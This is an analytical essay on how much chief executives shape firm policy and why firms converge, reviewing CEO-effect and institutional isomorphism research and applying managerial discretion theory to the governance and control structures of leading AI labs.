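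One of their results does suggest that the individual matters. Among CEOs who had led several firms, those who tended to invest heavily at every firm saw profits fall sharply after they died or were bereaved, while those who tended to invest little did not. This fits upper echelons theory better than disruption alone, but it depends on measuring the habits of managers who moved between firms, which has proved hard in later studies.

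A leader's death seems to hurt new firms most. Jenter and colleagues cite studies by Becker and Hvide in Norway and by Choi and colleagues (2025) in the United States, which both found that an entrepreneur's death greatly reduced a start-up's growth and chances of survival. They also cite Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, who found that share prices, dividends and return on assets fell at established German firms that forced out their Jewish executives under the Nazis. Those executives were removed because of persecution, so a board's wish for a new strategy can't explain the results.

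### Thinner evidence on policy

Most of this evidence concerns firms' value and earnings. A CEO can affect both by negotiating well or choosing good subordinates, without changing any policy that outsiders could measure. Judging whether a new leader would spend more on research or safety requires evidence about policies, and the evidence from sudden deaths is mixed. The table uses Jenter and colleagues' data to show how much larger the typical policy change was after a sudden death than at similar firms.

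| Policy | Extra change, in percentage points | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to earnings | 2.2 | Yes |
| Cash relative to assets | 1.2 | Weakly |
| Sales growth | about 6 | Weakly |
| Debt relative to assets | 2.0 | No |
| Asset growth | about 1 | No |
| Investment relative to assets | 0.0 | No |
| Research and development relative to assets | 0.0 | No |

Only the result for dividends is strong, and sales growth is hardly a policy, since it also depends on customers. New CEOs seem to change how much the firm pays out more readily than what it invests in. The zero results for investment and research are less conclusive than they look, because the margins of error are roughly 2 and 1 percentage points of assets, respectively, and only 49 firms reported research spending. A two-year window may also be too short to show changes in research programmes, which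 start and stop slowly.

Wernicke and colleagues used a different method to study social responsibility. The CEO effect they estimated was only slightly smaller, at 26.9 percent, in their sample with 359 exogenous departures. They conclude that the effect does not come from boards changing CEO and policy together. But many of these departures were ordinary retirements, which they define as those of CEOs aged 63 to 71 at firms with above-median return on assets. A board can anticipate such a retirement and plan a policy change to go with it.

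The larger difficulty is that, with the CEO-in-context method, slow drift in the scores could produce an effect of this size by itself, even when the previous CEO left for reasons unrelated to the firm. Wernicke and colleagues took their list of departures up to 2006 from Fee and colleagues, who had found no unusual variability in policy after exogenous departures. The two studies examined different policies and also used different tests. Fee and colleagues tested whether firms changed more than usual after the CEO left. Applying that test to social responsibility would mean comparing the change in scores after the 359 departures with the change over the same years at similar firms that kept their CEOs.

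## Judging how much freedom a leader has

The head of a gas pipeline company inherits pipes that will last for decades and needs a regulator's approval to change prices. The head of a perfume company can launch a scent, double the advertising budget or pull out of a country within a year. Averaging the CEO effect across the two companies would overstate the pipeline head's influence and understate the perfume head's.

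In 1987 Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed that leaders matter to the extent that they have managerial discretion, or freedom of choice. This connects the two theories, because what a firm does should depend mostly on its field when its leaders have little discretion and more on who they are as their discretion increases.

### What gives a leader room to choose

As Kleindienst and colleagues explain the theory, a leader has discretion over an action only if it is possible, the leader has thought of it, and it falls within the "zone of acceptance" of powerful stakeholders, meaning they either approve of it or cannot block it.

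Suppose three chief executives could each delay a product by six months for more safety tests. One never thinks of it. Another does, but the firm's bank would call in its loan. The third also thinks of it, and her investors complain but don't have the votes to stop her. Only the third has discretion over the delay.

Discretion has three sources. The first is the environment, which allows leaders more discretion when markets grow quickly, demand is unstable and there are few legal or quasi-legal constraints. The second is the organisation, which allows more when its board is weak, it has money and talent to spare, and old routines don't hold it back. The third is the leader's disposition, because people with high aspirations, political skill and a tolerance for ambiguity see or create options that others don't. Crossland and Hambrick later added national institutions as a fourth source.

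A leader with many options may still choose the status quo, as Hambrick and Finkelstein note in a passage quoted in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2022). One can predict fairly safely that a firm will keep its strategy if its leader has no alternative, but not that it will change strategy if its leader has one. The theory therefore predicts more variety among firms whose leaders have discretion. If a single firm behaves like its rivals, that is weak evidence that its leader had no choice.

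A researcher also has to judge a leader's discretion before looking at the outcome. If the researcher infers discretion from a large CEO effect and then uses that discretion to explain the effect, no result could contradict the explanation.

### Scoring and testing industries

Hambrick and Eric Abrahamson produced independent scores for industries in 1995, using a method that Hambrick and Quigley describe. A panel of academics rated the discretion of managers in 17 industries on a seven-point scale, and largely agreed with one another and with the securities analysts who covered those industries. Hambrick and Abrahamson then used regression to estimate the weight the panel had implicitly given to measurable features such as research spending, advertising, market growth and capital intensity (how much plant and equipment the business needs). They used the same weights to score 53 more industries.

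Computers scored 6.62 for how much freedom leaders have, and perfume and cosmetics scored 6.60. Drugstores (4.78) and hotels (4.67) were in the middle, while steel production (2.08) and gas transmission (2.01) scored lowest. These scores are based on industry features from 1985 to 1989, but scores that Hambrick and Quigley recalculated for later years correlated with the originals at about 0.80.

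Frontier AI would be hard to place on this scale. Its research spending and growth imply that leaders have a lot of discretion, as in the computer industry, but its data centres make it capital-intensive, which lowers the score.

Hambrick and Quigley's data covered 32 of the scored industries, which they divided into three groups. The table shows the CEO effect on return on assets (ROA) in each group.

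| Method | Low discretion | Medium discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO entered last | 17.9% | 15.6% | 21.5% |
| Multilevel model | 21.0% | 16.2% | 30.3% |
| CEO in context | 28.3% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

The theory predicts that the CEO effect rises steadily with discretion. Only the CEO in context method, which measures CEOs against what they inherited, shows this pattern. With both older methods, the effect is smallest in medium-discretion industries. With all three, the effect is larger in high-discretion industries than in low-discretion ones, although the difference is not statistically significant when the CEO variable is entered last.

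Hambrick and Quigley present the steady rise as a reason to trust their method. That argument assumes the theory of discretion is right, so the same result can't also independently support the theory. Better evidence is that leaders seem to matter more in high-discretion than in low-discretion industries whichever method researchers use. The number of CEOs doesn't explain this difference, because each group of industries has about 17 CEOs per 100 firm-years, so chance should inflate the three estimates by similar amounts. However, good and bad spells might last longer in some industries, which could produce part of the difference.

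Wernicke and colleagues found a smaller gap for social responsibility. They compared the top and bottom 40 percent of industries by discretion score and left out the middle, which is harder to classify. The CEO effect was 32.7 percent in high-discretion industries and 27.0 percent in low-discretion ones. The gap was almost the same between CEOs who inherited plenty of spare resources (32.9 percent) and those who inherited few (27.0 percent). Both gaps are in the predicted direction. But with this method, slow drift in scores can look like a CEO effect, so a difference of six points might mean only that scores drift at different speeds in the two groups.

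### Countries and owners

Crossland and Hambrick found a far greater CEO effect in the United States than in Japan. According to Quigley and Hambrick, Crossland and Hambrick attributed the difference to culture, since Americans give individuals more leeway to act and tolerate more uncertainty and risk. In a later comparison of 15 countries, Crossland and Hambrick ranked the United States first for discretion and Sweden sixth. The CEO effect on ROA was 15.5 percent for the American firms and 9.9 percent for the Swedish ones.

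The Swedish figure came from only 25 very large companies. When Quigley, Chirico and Baù studied 178 listed Swedish firms, they found an effect of 16.6 percent, higher than the American figure. Comparisons between countries can therefore depend heavily on which firms represent each country.

Findings from China are harder to reconcile with the view that American leaders are unusually free. Kleindienst and colleagues found a leader effect of 26.5 percent there for 2003 to 2017, against 17.8 percent in the United States. For China, they measured the chairman's influence, because the chairman is usually the controlling shareholder and makes the main decisions. They suggest that such a chairman faces less opposition than an American CEO who depends on other people's votes. If so, a firm's ownership may affect its leader's freedom more than its country does.

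The Swedish study also examined ownership by comparing the listed firms with 1,501 private firms that had more than 250 employees. There were good reasons to expect a difference in either direction.

| Feature of private firms | Likely effect on the CEO's influence |
|---|---|
| Less access to capital | Lower, because some strategies cost too much |
| A few powerful owners | Lower, if they overrule the CEO |
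| CEO's own wealth tied up in the firm | Lower, because the CEO takes fewer risks |
| No quarterly targets from the stock market | Higher, because plans can take longer to pay off |
| Less regulation and disclosure | Higher, because the CEO needs fewer approvals |

The CEO effect on ROA was 23.8 percent in private firms and 16.6 percent in listed ones. When Quigley and colleagues matched 174 firms of each kind by industry, profitability and size, the gap widened to 27.6 against 16.4 percent. In the full samples, the typical difference associated with a CEO was about 6.7 points of ROA in private firms and 5.0 in listed ones, so the higher percentage in private firms reflects larger differences between CEOs' results, not just a different total in the denominator.

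The researchers don't claim that private ownership causes the difference. A powerful owner can also either reduce or increase a CEO's discretion. A hired CEO has less discretion if one family holds all the shares, but a CEO who holds them personally has more.

### Decades and crises

Quigley and Hambrick also found a rise in the CEO effect among American firms when they used multilevel models, which put the effect at 13.8 percent in 1950–1969 and 22.9 percent in 1990–2009. They argue that discretion grew because later CEOs could choose from more strategies that investors regarded as legitimate, had pay packages that rewarded bold moves, and faced shareholders who wanted something new. They also cite research showing that firms' strategies became more varied within industries between 1980 and 2000. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that every field will keep converging, and it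 fits the idea that the pressure to conform had weakened.

A crisis should quickly reduce a leader's discretion, because money runs short and lenders watch more closely. Kleindienst and colleagues report that the CEO effect on ROA at American firms fell by almost half during the financial crisis. But the CEO effect is measured as a share of the variation in ROA, and ROA varied much more in those years, so the share could have fallen even if CEOs affected ROA as much as before. The last row of the table therefore converts the CEO effect into points of ROA.

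| | 2003–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO effect on ROA | 18.9% | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Standard deviation of ROA, in points | 10.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Typical difference that went with a CEO, in points | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

By this measure, American CEOs had about as much influence on ROA during the crisis as before it, while other factors came to affect profits more. The evidence for a real loss of influence is stronger for American firms' return on sales, where the same calculation gives a fall from 9.7 to 6.6 points, and for ROA in China, where it gives a fall from 3.6 to 2.1 points.

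Kleindienst and colleagues also divided firms by how much cash and debt they had before the crisis. In the United States, the CEO effect on ROA fell by 15.7 percentage points at firms with few resources and by 8.1 points at firms with many. This supports the claim that spare money gives leaders discretion, although the larger drop may also reflect more erratic profits at weaker firms.

The CEO effect on the ratio of firms' market value to their book value moved the other way, rising from 17.2 to 32.5 percent before falling to 10.2 percent. Investors may have paid more attention to the CEO when the accounts were less useful for predicting the future. A leader can therefore seem more important to investors without having gained any control over the business.

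### Who can dismiss the leaders of AI labs

Nobody has published a discretion score for individual AI labs, but the sources of discretion can serve as a checklist. The table starts with control of each lab as of late 2026.

| Leader | Founder or co-founder? | Who controls the votes | Who can dismiss the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | The board |
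| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | A trust for most board seats, seven co-founders for most other votes | The board |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes | Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Yes | Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Yes | Musk | Nobody without his consent |

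Founder status hardly distinguishes the five leaders. It probably gives all of them more authority than a hired manager, and the larger swings in profit after founders' sudden deaths suggest that founders' personal qualities matter more. But Hassabis sold his company to Google in 2014 and has a superior. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, which a leader with full control could have adopted without asking, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

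Zuckerberg and Musk are the hardest to remove, because some of their companies' shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 13 percent of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founder has 130 votes for every 87 the others have, or about 60 percent of the total. Zuckerberg controls Meta in roughly this way. Its directors can advise him, but he can replace any who try to dismiss him. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has no such protection, so he keeps his discretion only as long as Zuckerberg agrees.

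Anthropic's arrangements are more complicated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of shares, of which the public can buy one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to list its shares, sets out who votes on what:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors.
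- A company that belongs to seven co-founders, the Founder LLC, gets 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Ordinary shareholders have one vote per share, but can't outvote the founders on those matters.
- Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes.
- Employees other than the co-founders get special shares that carry votes on a few limited matters.

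This protects Amodei from outside investors much as Zuckerberg's shares protect Zuckerberg, but it doesn't protect Amodei from the trust or his co-founders. Seven people share the founders' votes, and Dina (2026) points out in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that one co-founder is not among them. If the seven disagreed with Amodei, the 50.1 percent would constrain him. The structure therefore gives discretion more to a small team than to one chief executive.

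The trust's power also has limits. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the arrangement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. A trustee who wanted to replace Amodei would then need to consider whether the staff would side with him.

Altman has no block of votes like Zuckerberg's, and OpenAI gave him no shares when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit foundation can replace the company's directors, and the directors can dismiss him. Formally, he is the least secure of the four leaders who run their own companies. His position depends more on support from staff and investors, which helped bring him back within days after the board removed him in November 2023.

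### Money, chips and staff

Outside capital gives a leader more options and more people to satisfy. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Spare money seems to increase a leader's discretion, and this is a great deal of it. But he puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year, so the commitments equal almost 12 years of sales at that rate. They fall due over many years, and sales have been growing quickly, by 45 percent in that quarter alone. If growth stopped, though, Amodei would have to find far more money than the company has in the bank.

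Much of what an AI lab commits to spend is hard to reverse. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. As the company signs more leases, it can train larger models, and it becomes harder for any leader to decide not to train them.

Suppliers can also have more influence than their voting rights suggest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Investors with non-voting shares can't choose directors, but those who are also suppliers can still raise prices or serve another customer first. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of the company after the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI also agreed at that time to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

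Zuckerberg depends less on new investors because Meta's advertising business pays for its AI work, although he still needs chips from other companies. Hassabis has perhaps the best resources of the five, because Alphabet has large profits, its own data centres and chips of its own design. These resources protect Google DeepMind from outsiders, but Hassabis depends on Pichai and the board, who decide how much of them the lab gets. Musk owns data centres through SpaceX and can draw on its rocket and satellite businesses, but since its 2026 listing he also has public shareholders, who can sell their shares even if they can't outvote him.

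Skilled staff can limit even leaders whom shareholders can't remove. AI researchers have many employers to choose from and can start rival firms, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. By February 2026, half of the twelve founders of xAI, which became SpaceX's AI division, had left. Musk kept his votes but still needed researchers to train models. Staff can also increase a leader's discretion, as at OpenAI in 2023, when their threat to leave weakened the board. Whether they limit or increase it probably depends on whether they agree with the leader's aims.

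Law narrows the choices of all five to a similar degree, because most rules for frontier AI apply to every large developer. Company law is an exception. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it easier for directors to defend a decision that costs money, such as withholding a model, but doesn't oblige them to make one.

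How much freedom these leaders have also depends on the decision. Any of the five could probably move another 2 percent of the budget they control to safety research, since few investors or suppliers would fight over it. Their freedom to stop work on frontier models varies much more. Zuckerberg could stop and still have a profitable advertising company, so he may have the most discretion here, though perhaps little wish to use it. Hassabis would need Pichai's agreement. Altman and Amodei would give up their companies' main business and still owe money for computing power they no longer needed.

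Mowshowitz finds a similar distinction in Anthropic's filing, which he reads as a promise to embed evaluators in the company whatever its rivals do, but to slow development only if the whole industry does. According to him, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. If its leaders believe this, they have less discretion by Hambrick and Finkelstein's definition, even if they are wrong, because they would hardly consider an option they expect to ruin the company. But a company that wants to sell shares has reason to sound commercial, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing downplays how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

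## Telling apart the pressures that make firms alike

Institutional theorists expect firms to resemble one another when their leaders have little discretion. The resemblance can have several causes, and anyone who wants to change what the firms do needs to know which one applies. Suppose every large bank in a country gives its head of risk a seat on the executive committee. If a regulator demanded this, a new rule will change it. If the banks copied the market leader, persuading that one bank may be enough. If risk managers all learnt on the same courses that they belong on the committee, the courses are the most important thing to change. If the banks do it because it prevents losses, it will be very hard to change.

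### What each pressure predicts

Coercive pressure should be strong where a firm depends on one source for something essential, such as money, a licence or most of its sales. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, note that researchers usually measure it either by this kind of dependence or by legal mandates. If a carmaker asks its suppliers to adopt a quality system, a supplier that makes 80 percent of its sales to the carmaker will probably adopt it within months, whatever other suppliers do. One that makes only 5 percent of its sales to the carmaker may never adopt it.

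Powell has since said that this part of the theory sounds like resource dependence, a separate theory that organisations do what those who provide their essential resources want. The overlap is awkward for the theory of isomorphism, because a firm that complies to keep its main customer may not be seeking legitimacy.

Mimetic pressure should be strong where managers can't tell which methods work, or where an organisation's goals are unclear. Copying saves them from having to work out a solution themselves. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that it also protects them, because a manager whose copied practice fails has only done what others would have done. One of his examples is zero-tolerance policing, which other American cities copied from New York although nobody could establish that it had caused crime to fall.

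Normative pressure should be strong where managers have the same training and belong to the same networks. Heugens and Lander say that graduates bring their profession's standards into a firm and apply them as they rise through the ranks, which can take decades. They say a new standard can spread much sooner through directors who sit on several boards and managers who meet through trade associations.

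In practice, mimetic and normative pressure are hard to separate. Heugens and Lander mention that firms can copy each other unintentionally when staff change employers, but hiring people with similar training is also a way that normative pressure makes firms alike. If a new head of risk brings a committee structure from her old bank, it helps to ask whether risk managers from other banks would have brought the same one. If so, the structure is probably standard in the profession, and the pressure is normative. Otherwise, her new employer has copied her old bank, which is mimetic.

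### When the practice simply works better

Competition can make firms alike, which researchers call competitive isomorphism. A practice that lowers costs spreads because managers notice the saving or because firms without it go out of business. Beckert expects the effect to be strongest where firms sell highly standardised products and so have to compete on cost. The table compares the predictions for competition with those for the other three pressures.

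| Pressure | Who adopts first | When | After whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | The firms that depend most on the party making the demand | Soon after the demand | No other firm in particular |
| Mimetic | The firms least sure what to do | Slowly, then faster as examples accumulate | Firms that they can see and that are numerous or successful |
| Normative | The firms with the most members of the profession | As trained people arrive and gain influence | Firms that share staff or associations with them |
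| Competitive | The firms that gain most from the practice | As its cost falls or its benefits become clear | Firms that the practice has made more efficient |

A graph of how many firms have adopted a practice can't usually separate mimetic from competitive isomorphism. Suppose that in one field of 100 firms, five have a practice at the start, and each remaining firm's chance of adopting it in the next year is 0.8 times the share that already have it. In another field, firms don't copy each other. The price of the practice falls steadily, and each firm adopts it once the price drops below what the practice is worth to that firm. The adoption times follow a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 4.4 years and a standard deviation of 2.4 years.

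| Firms with the practice after | 0 years | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm copies the others | 5 | 9 | 15 | 26 | 41 | 60 | 79 | 92 |
| Each firm decides for itself | 3 | 8 | 16 | 28 | 43 | 60 | 75 | 86 |

Both fields produce the S-shaped adoption curve that people often take as a sign of contagion. The order in which firms adopt is more informative. In the first field, a firm's own gain is unrelated to when it adopts, while in the second, the firms that gain most always adopt first.

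Another test is how a practice pays off. A practice that spreads through competition should pay even if nobody outside the firm knows about it. A heat exchanger cuts a dairy's fuel bill whether or not customers have heard of it, whereas a certificate helps only if a customer or an inspector reads it. Higher profits alone don't show which pressure spread the practice, because legitimacy can raise profits too, for example when a bank lends more cheaply to a firm it considers properly run. A researcher therefore has to find out what raised the profits. Lower costs per unit suggest competitive isomorphism, while cheaper loans or easier access to contracts suggest that outsiders rewarded conformity.

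### Three ways of copying

Heugens and Lander use Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner's 1997 typology, which distinguishes three ways that firms choose whom to copy. In frequency-based imitation, a firm does what many others do. In trait-based imitation, it does what large or generally successful firms do, whether or not the practice made them successful. In outcome-based imitation, it adopts a practice that seems to have had good results for the firms that tried it.

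Suppose a hospital needs to buy a patient records system. Of the ten other hospitals in its region, seven use system A, and the two largest use system B. The last one uses system C and has reported far fewer prescribing errors since installing it. Frequency-based imitation would lead the hospital to A, trait-based imitation to B and outcome-based imitation to C. If the two largest hospitals and the one with fewer errors had also used A, all three kinds of imitation would have led to A, and an observer couldn't tell from the purchase which one the hospital had followed.

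Outcome-based imitation, in which firms copy practices that seem to have worked for others, is close to ordinary learning and can spread better practices. It can also mislead, because apparent success may be luck. For example, a hospital that has an unusually bad year will probably have fewer errors the next year even if it buys nothing new. Where nobody can yet observe results, as with AI labs' plans for preventing catastrophes, firms can judge a practice only by how many firms have already adopted it and the standing of those firms.

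### Civil service reform in American cities

The best-known study to separate these explanations by timing, *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983), examined why American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform introduced fixed procedures for filling city jobs, which politicians had often given to their supporters. Some states required cities to adopt it and others let cities choose, so Tolbert and Zucker could compare how the reform spread with and without coercion.

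Where a state required the reform, it spread quickly and directly from the state to each city. Elsewhere it spread gradually, and the reasons for adopting it changed. Before about 1915, a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters were trying to solve particular administrative problems. Among later adopters, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that people had by then come to expect a properly run city to have the reform.

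Their approach is to test whether the organisations that adopt a practice are the ones with a use for it, which avoids having to measure legitimacy, a hard thing to do decades after the event. The conclusion is therefore partly an inference by elimination, and it is only as good as the measures of need. If the problems that civil service procedures solved in 1925 differed from those of 1885, city characteristics that measured the old problems would stop predicting adoption even if every city was still acting on its own needs.

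Another possible objection is that the cities yet to adopt the reform differed less in their need for it, because those with the greatest need had already adopted it. Suppose that need is spread evenly from 1 to 10 and correlates at 0.5 with how soon a city adopts the reform. Once every city with a need of 7 or more has adopted it, need among the rest runs only from 1 to 6, and its variance falls from 8.25 to 2.92. The correlation then falls to about 0.32, even though need matters as much as before. This could weaken the link between need and adoption but would not eliminate it. Tolbert and Zucker report that the link disappeared, which still favours their explanation.

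Legal pressure can also spread practices beyond those a law specifically orders. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, followed personnel practices in 52 organisations to explain why formal grievance procedures for employees without a union became common. She argues that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s spread these procedures by creating a normative environment in which arbitrary treatment of staff looked illegitimate. On this account the pressure was both coercive and normative, so a researcher who recorded only that a law came first, or only what personnel managers considered good practice, would describe just part of the process.

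### Weak correlations in 51 studies

Heugens and Lander's meta-analysis combined the results of 51 studies of isomorphism. The studies provided 234 correlations, of which 184 related one of the three pressures to how closely organisations conformed. Heugens and Lander weighted each correlation by its sample size and corrected for some known sources of error, such as imprecise measures. The table shows the range in which they estimate 80 percent of the true correlations lie.

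| Pressure | Correlations | Average | Range | Average squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | 0.07 | −0.16 to 0.30 | 0.5% |
| Mimetic | 89 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 | 0.7% |
| Normative | 39 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.28 | 0.9% |

On average, each pressure accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. Yet Heugens and Lander report strong support for mimetic pressure and only mixed support for the other two. By strong support they mean consistent support, since the whole range for mimetic pressure is above zero, while the other two ranges include negative values. Two years later, in *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)*, Heugens and Lander (2009) concluded that social structure has a weak influence. The two conclusions are compatible because an effect can be consistent but small.

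Normative pressure, however, has a higher average correlation than mimetic pressure in the 2007 paper's results, although the text describes the mimetic link as the strongest of the three. Coercive pressure has the lowest average only because the studies with the largest samples looked at organisations' formal structure, where its correlation was 0.02. For policies and strategies, its correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.11 for normative and 0.09 for mimetic pressure. Conformity in policy had a correlation of 0.21 with dependence on others for resources and 0.13 with state influence.

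Even the consistency of mimetic pressure is open to some doubt. About 97 percent of the 6.4 million observations behind that result come from studies of frequency-based imitation and conformity in policy. Because larger samples get more weight, a few very large datasets may account for much of the apparent agreement. The correlations with conformity in policy were 0.08 for frequency-based imitation and 0.07 for trait-based imitation. For outcome-based imitation the paper reports 0.007, but both of its intervals are centred on 0.018, which is probably the correct figure. Either way, the ten correlations for outcome-based imitation provide hardly any evidence that firms copy what worked for others.

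Professional training had by far the highest correlation with conformity in policy, at 0.31, compared with 0.08 for professional networks. But the 0.31 estimate is based on only seven correlations, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.53.

Several features of this research make a field's influence look smaller than it is. Most importantly, a study within one field can detect only the effects of unequal exposure to a pressure, so it misses any pressure that affects every firm equally, like the law in the earlier example of five firms' safety spending. Poor stand-ins also lower the correlations, as they do when researchers use a chief executive's age to represent caution.

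Correlations are also bound to be low when few firms adopt a practice in any one year. Suppose half the firms in a field are under pressure to adopt a practice. Each year, among firms that still lack it, 4 percent of those under pressure adopt it, compared with 2 percent of the others. In the first year, the correlation between pressure and adoption is only about 0.06. But after 20 years, 56 percent of the firms under pressure have the practice, compared with 33 percent of the others. Heugens and Lander corrected for the information lost when researchers reduce a continuous measure to yes or no, so their averages may already account for part of this problem.

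Other features of the studies probably make the field's influence look larger. Studies that observed organisations only once reported correlations about 0.11 higher than studies that followed them over the years. Heugens and Lander suggest that fields converge in some periods and diverge in others. A simpler possibility is that more of the correlation in the one-time studies has some other cause, because they can't establish whether the pressure came before the practice. Published correlations also rose by about 0.007 a year, or 0.15 over two decades, which is more than any of the three averages. Heugens and Lander suspect that as the theory became established, researchers found it harder to publish results that contradicted it. Unpublished results were almost as favourable as published ones, but only four of the 51 studies were unpublished.

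The correlations were also about 0.09 lower in the United States than elsewhere and about 0.42 higher in the media than in the comparison sectors. DiMaggio and Powell developed their theory partly from research on book publishers and public television, so they may have started from organisations that conform more readily than most.

Organisations that conformed tended to do better. The average correlation between conformity and benefits of all kinds was 0.23. For symbolic benefits, such as reputation and public endorsement, it was 0.18 and fairly consistent. For substantive benefits, such as lower costs or a higher share price, it was 0.24 but varied widely, with an 80 percent range from −0.15 to 0.63. The 2009 article concludes that conformity improves both. The link with substantive benefits is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms conform only for appearances, but it doesn't show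 that the shared practices were efficient, because investors may have rewarded the conformity itself.

### Similarity mistaken for mimicry

The sociologists Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein argued in 1999 that researchers had used DiMaggio and Powell's paper selectively. They said that too many studies focused on mimetic pressure, and that when firms adopted the same practice, researchers called it mimicry without ruling out coercive or normative pressure. The imbalance persisted in the studies Heugens and Lander later collected, where 89 of the 184 correlations on the three pressures (48 percent) were about mimicry.

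Researchers are probably drawn to frequency-based imitation partly because it is easier to test for than normative pressure. They need little more than the dates on which firms adopted a practice, which show how many others had it before each new adoption. Testing for normative pressure requires finding out where hundreds of managers studied and which associations they joined.

The convenient measure can indicate imitation where there is none. In the field described above where each firm decides for itself, about 5 percent of the firms without the practice adopt it in the first year and about 45 percent in the seventh. A study of frequency-based imitation would look for this rise in the adoption rate as the number of earlier adopters grows. Here the falling price causes the entire rise, but a steadily tightening law or a growing supply of trained staff could produce the same rise.

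A better test uses differences in what firms can observe. Suppose 30 hospitals have adopted a practice, but the managers of another hospital have contact with only three of them. If imitation is the cause, adoption by those three should affect the hospital more than adoption by the other 27. However, the managers may be in contact because they trained together, so the cause could still be normative. The test is more convincing when the contact arose for an unrelated reason, such as a shared car park.

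### When the same pressures drive firms apart

Beckert objects to another habit in this research, looking only for convergence. He argues that coercive, mimetic, normative and competitive pressure can each make organisations either more alike or more different. His examples mostly concern states rather than firms, but he sees no evidence that the mechanisms work very differently in organisations.

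A powerful party can impose its own model, as the United States did with democratic reforms in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. But it may also prefer that those under its power differ from it or from each other. Colonial powers gave their subjects institutions and political rights quite unlike those at home. A parent company might insist that one subsidiary sell at low prices and another at high prices, so that the two don't compete.

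Professional training makes organisations alike only as far as the training is alike. Beckert cites Frank Dobbin's research on nineteenth-century railways, in which France, Britain and the United States started from similar conditions but organised the industry differently because their policymakers had different ideas about regulation. If managers are trained alike within each country but differently across countries, firms will become more alike within each country and less alike between countries.

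People facing uncertainty imitate an available model only if they regard it as legitimate. In the early twentieth century, German lawmakers rejected an estate tax on the British model partly because they considered it foreign, without much argument about its economic effects. Competition can push firms to differ. The sociologist Harrison White argued that producers watch each other to find a position nobody else occupies. If two bakeries on a street sell the same bread, a third may do better selling cakes.

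The meta-analysis gives Beckert's argument some support. If the true correlations between pressure and conformity follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Heugens and Lander report, about 35 percent of those for coercive pressure and 25 percent of those for normative pressure are negative. In those settings, organisations under more pressure conform less. The share for mimetic pressure is only about 1 percent, so the argument has the least support there. Some of the negative correlations may come from poor measures rather than real divergence.

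A theory in which every pressure can cause either convergence or divergence risks fitting any result. Beckert avoids this in principle by naming the conditions for each. He expects convergence where a strong outside power wants it, where decision-makers share a way of seeing the problem, where the people affected accept the model, and where firms compete directly because their products are alike. He expects divergence where defenders of existing arrangements are powerful, where a new practice doesn't fit the organisation's others, or where firms can specialise. He admits that these conditions are still rather vague, so a researcher who uses them should decide which ones hold before checking whether the firms converged.

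### Classifying a case of convergence

The tests below follow the order of Powell's summary of the theory, which begins with competition. They use the example of banks that give the head of risk a seat on the executive committee.

1. Establish that the banks have grown more alike. This takes the same banks at two dates, including any that have since failed or merged. If nearly all of them already had the arrangement 30 years ago, there is a shared practice to explain but no recent convergence.
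2. Find out whether the practice pays when nobody is watching. If banks with the seat lose less on loans of similar quality, and banks without it tend to fail or lose business, competition may be enough to explain the pattern. If the only gain is a better rating from outsiders, it is not.
3. Check that the banks belong to one organisational field. If they have little contact with one another, similar problems may have led them separately to the same answer.
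4. Look for a demand with a date. If a regulator or a major investor asked for the seat, adoption should jump soon afterwards among the banks it has power over and not among the rest. A jump in both groups suggests another cause.
5. Trace the people. If adoption tends to follow the arrival of managers with a particular qualification, at banks that face no demand as well as those that do, normative pressure is the likelier explanation.
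6. Test for copying last, and say in advance who the model is. The test should concentrate on banks for which the most common arrangement, the market leader's arrangement and the one with the best results are not the same. It should also check that banks respond to rivals they can observe and not to those they can't.
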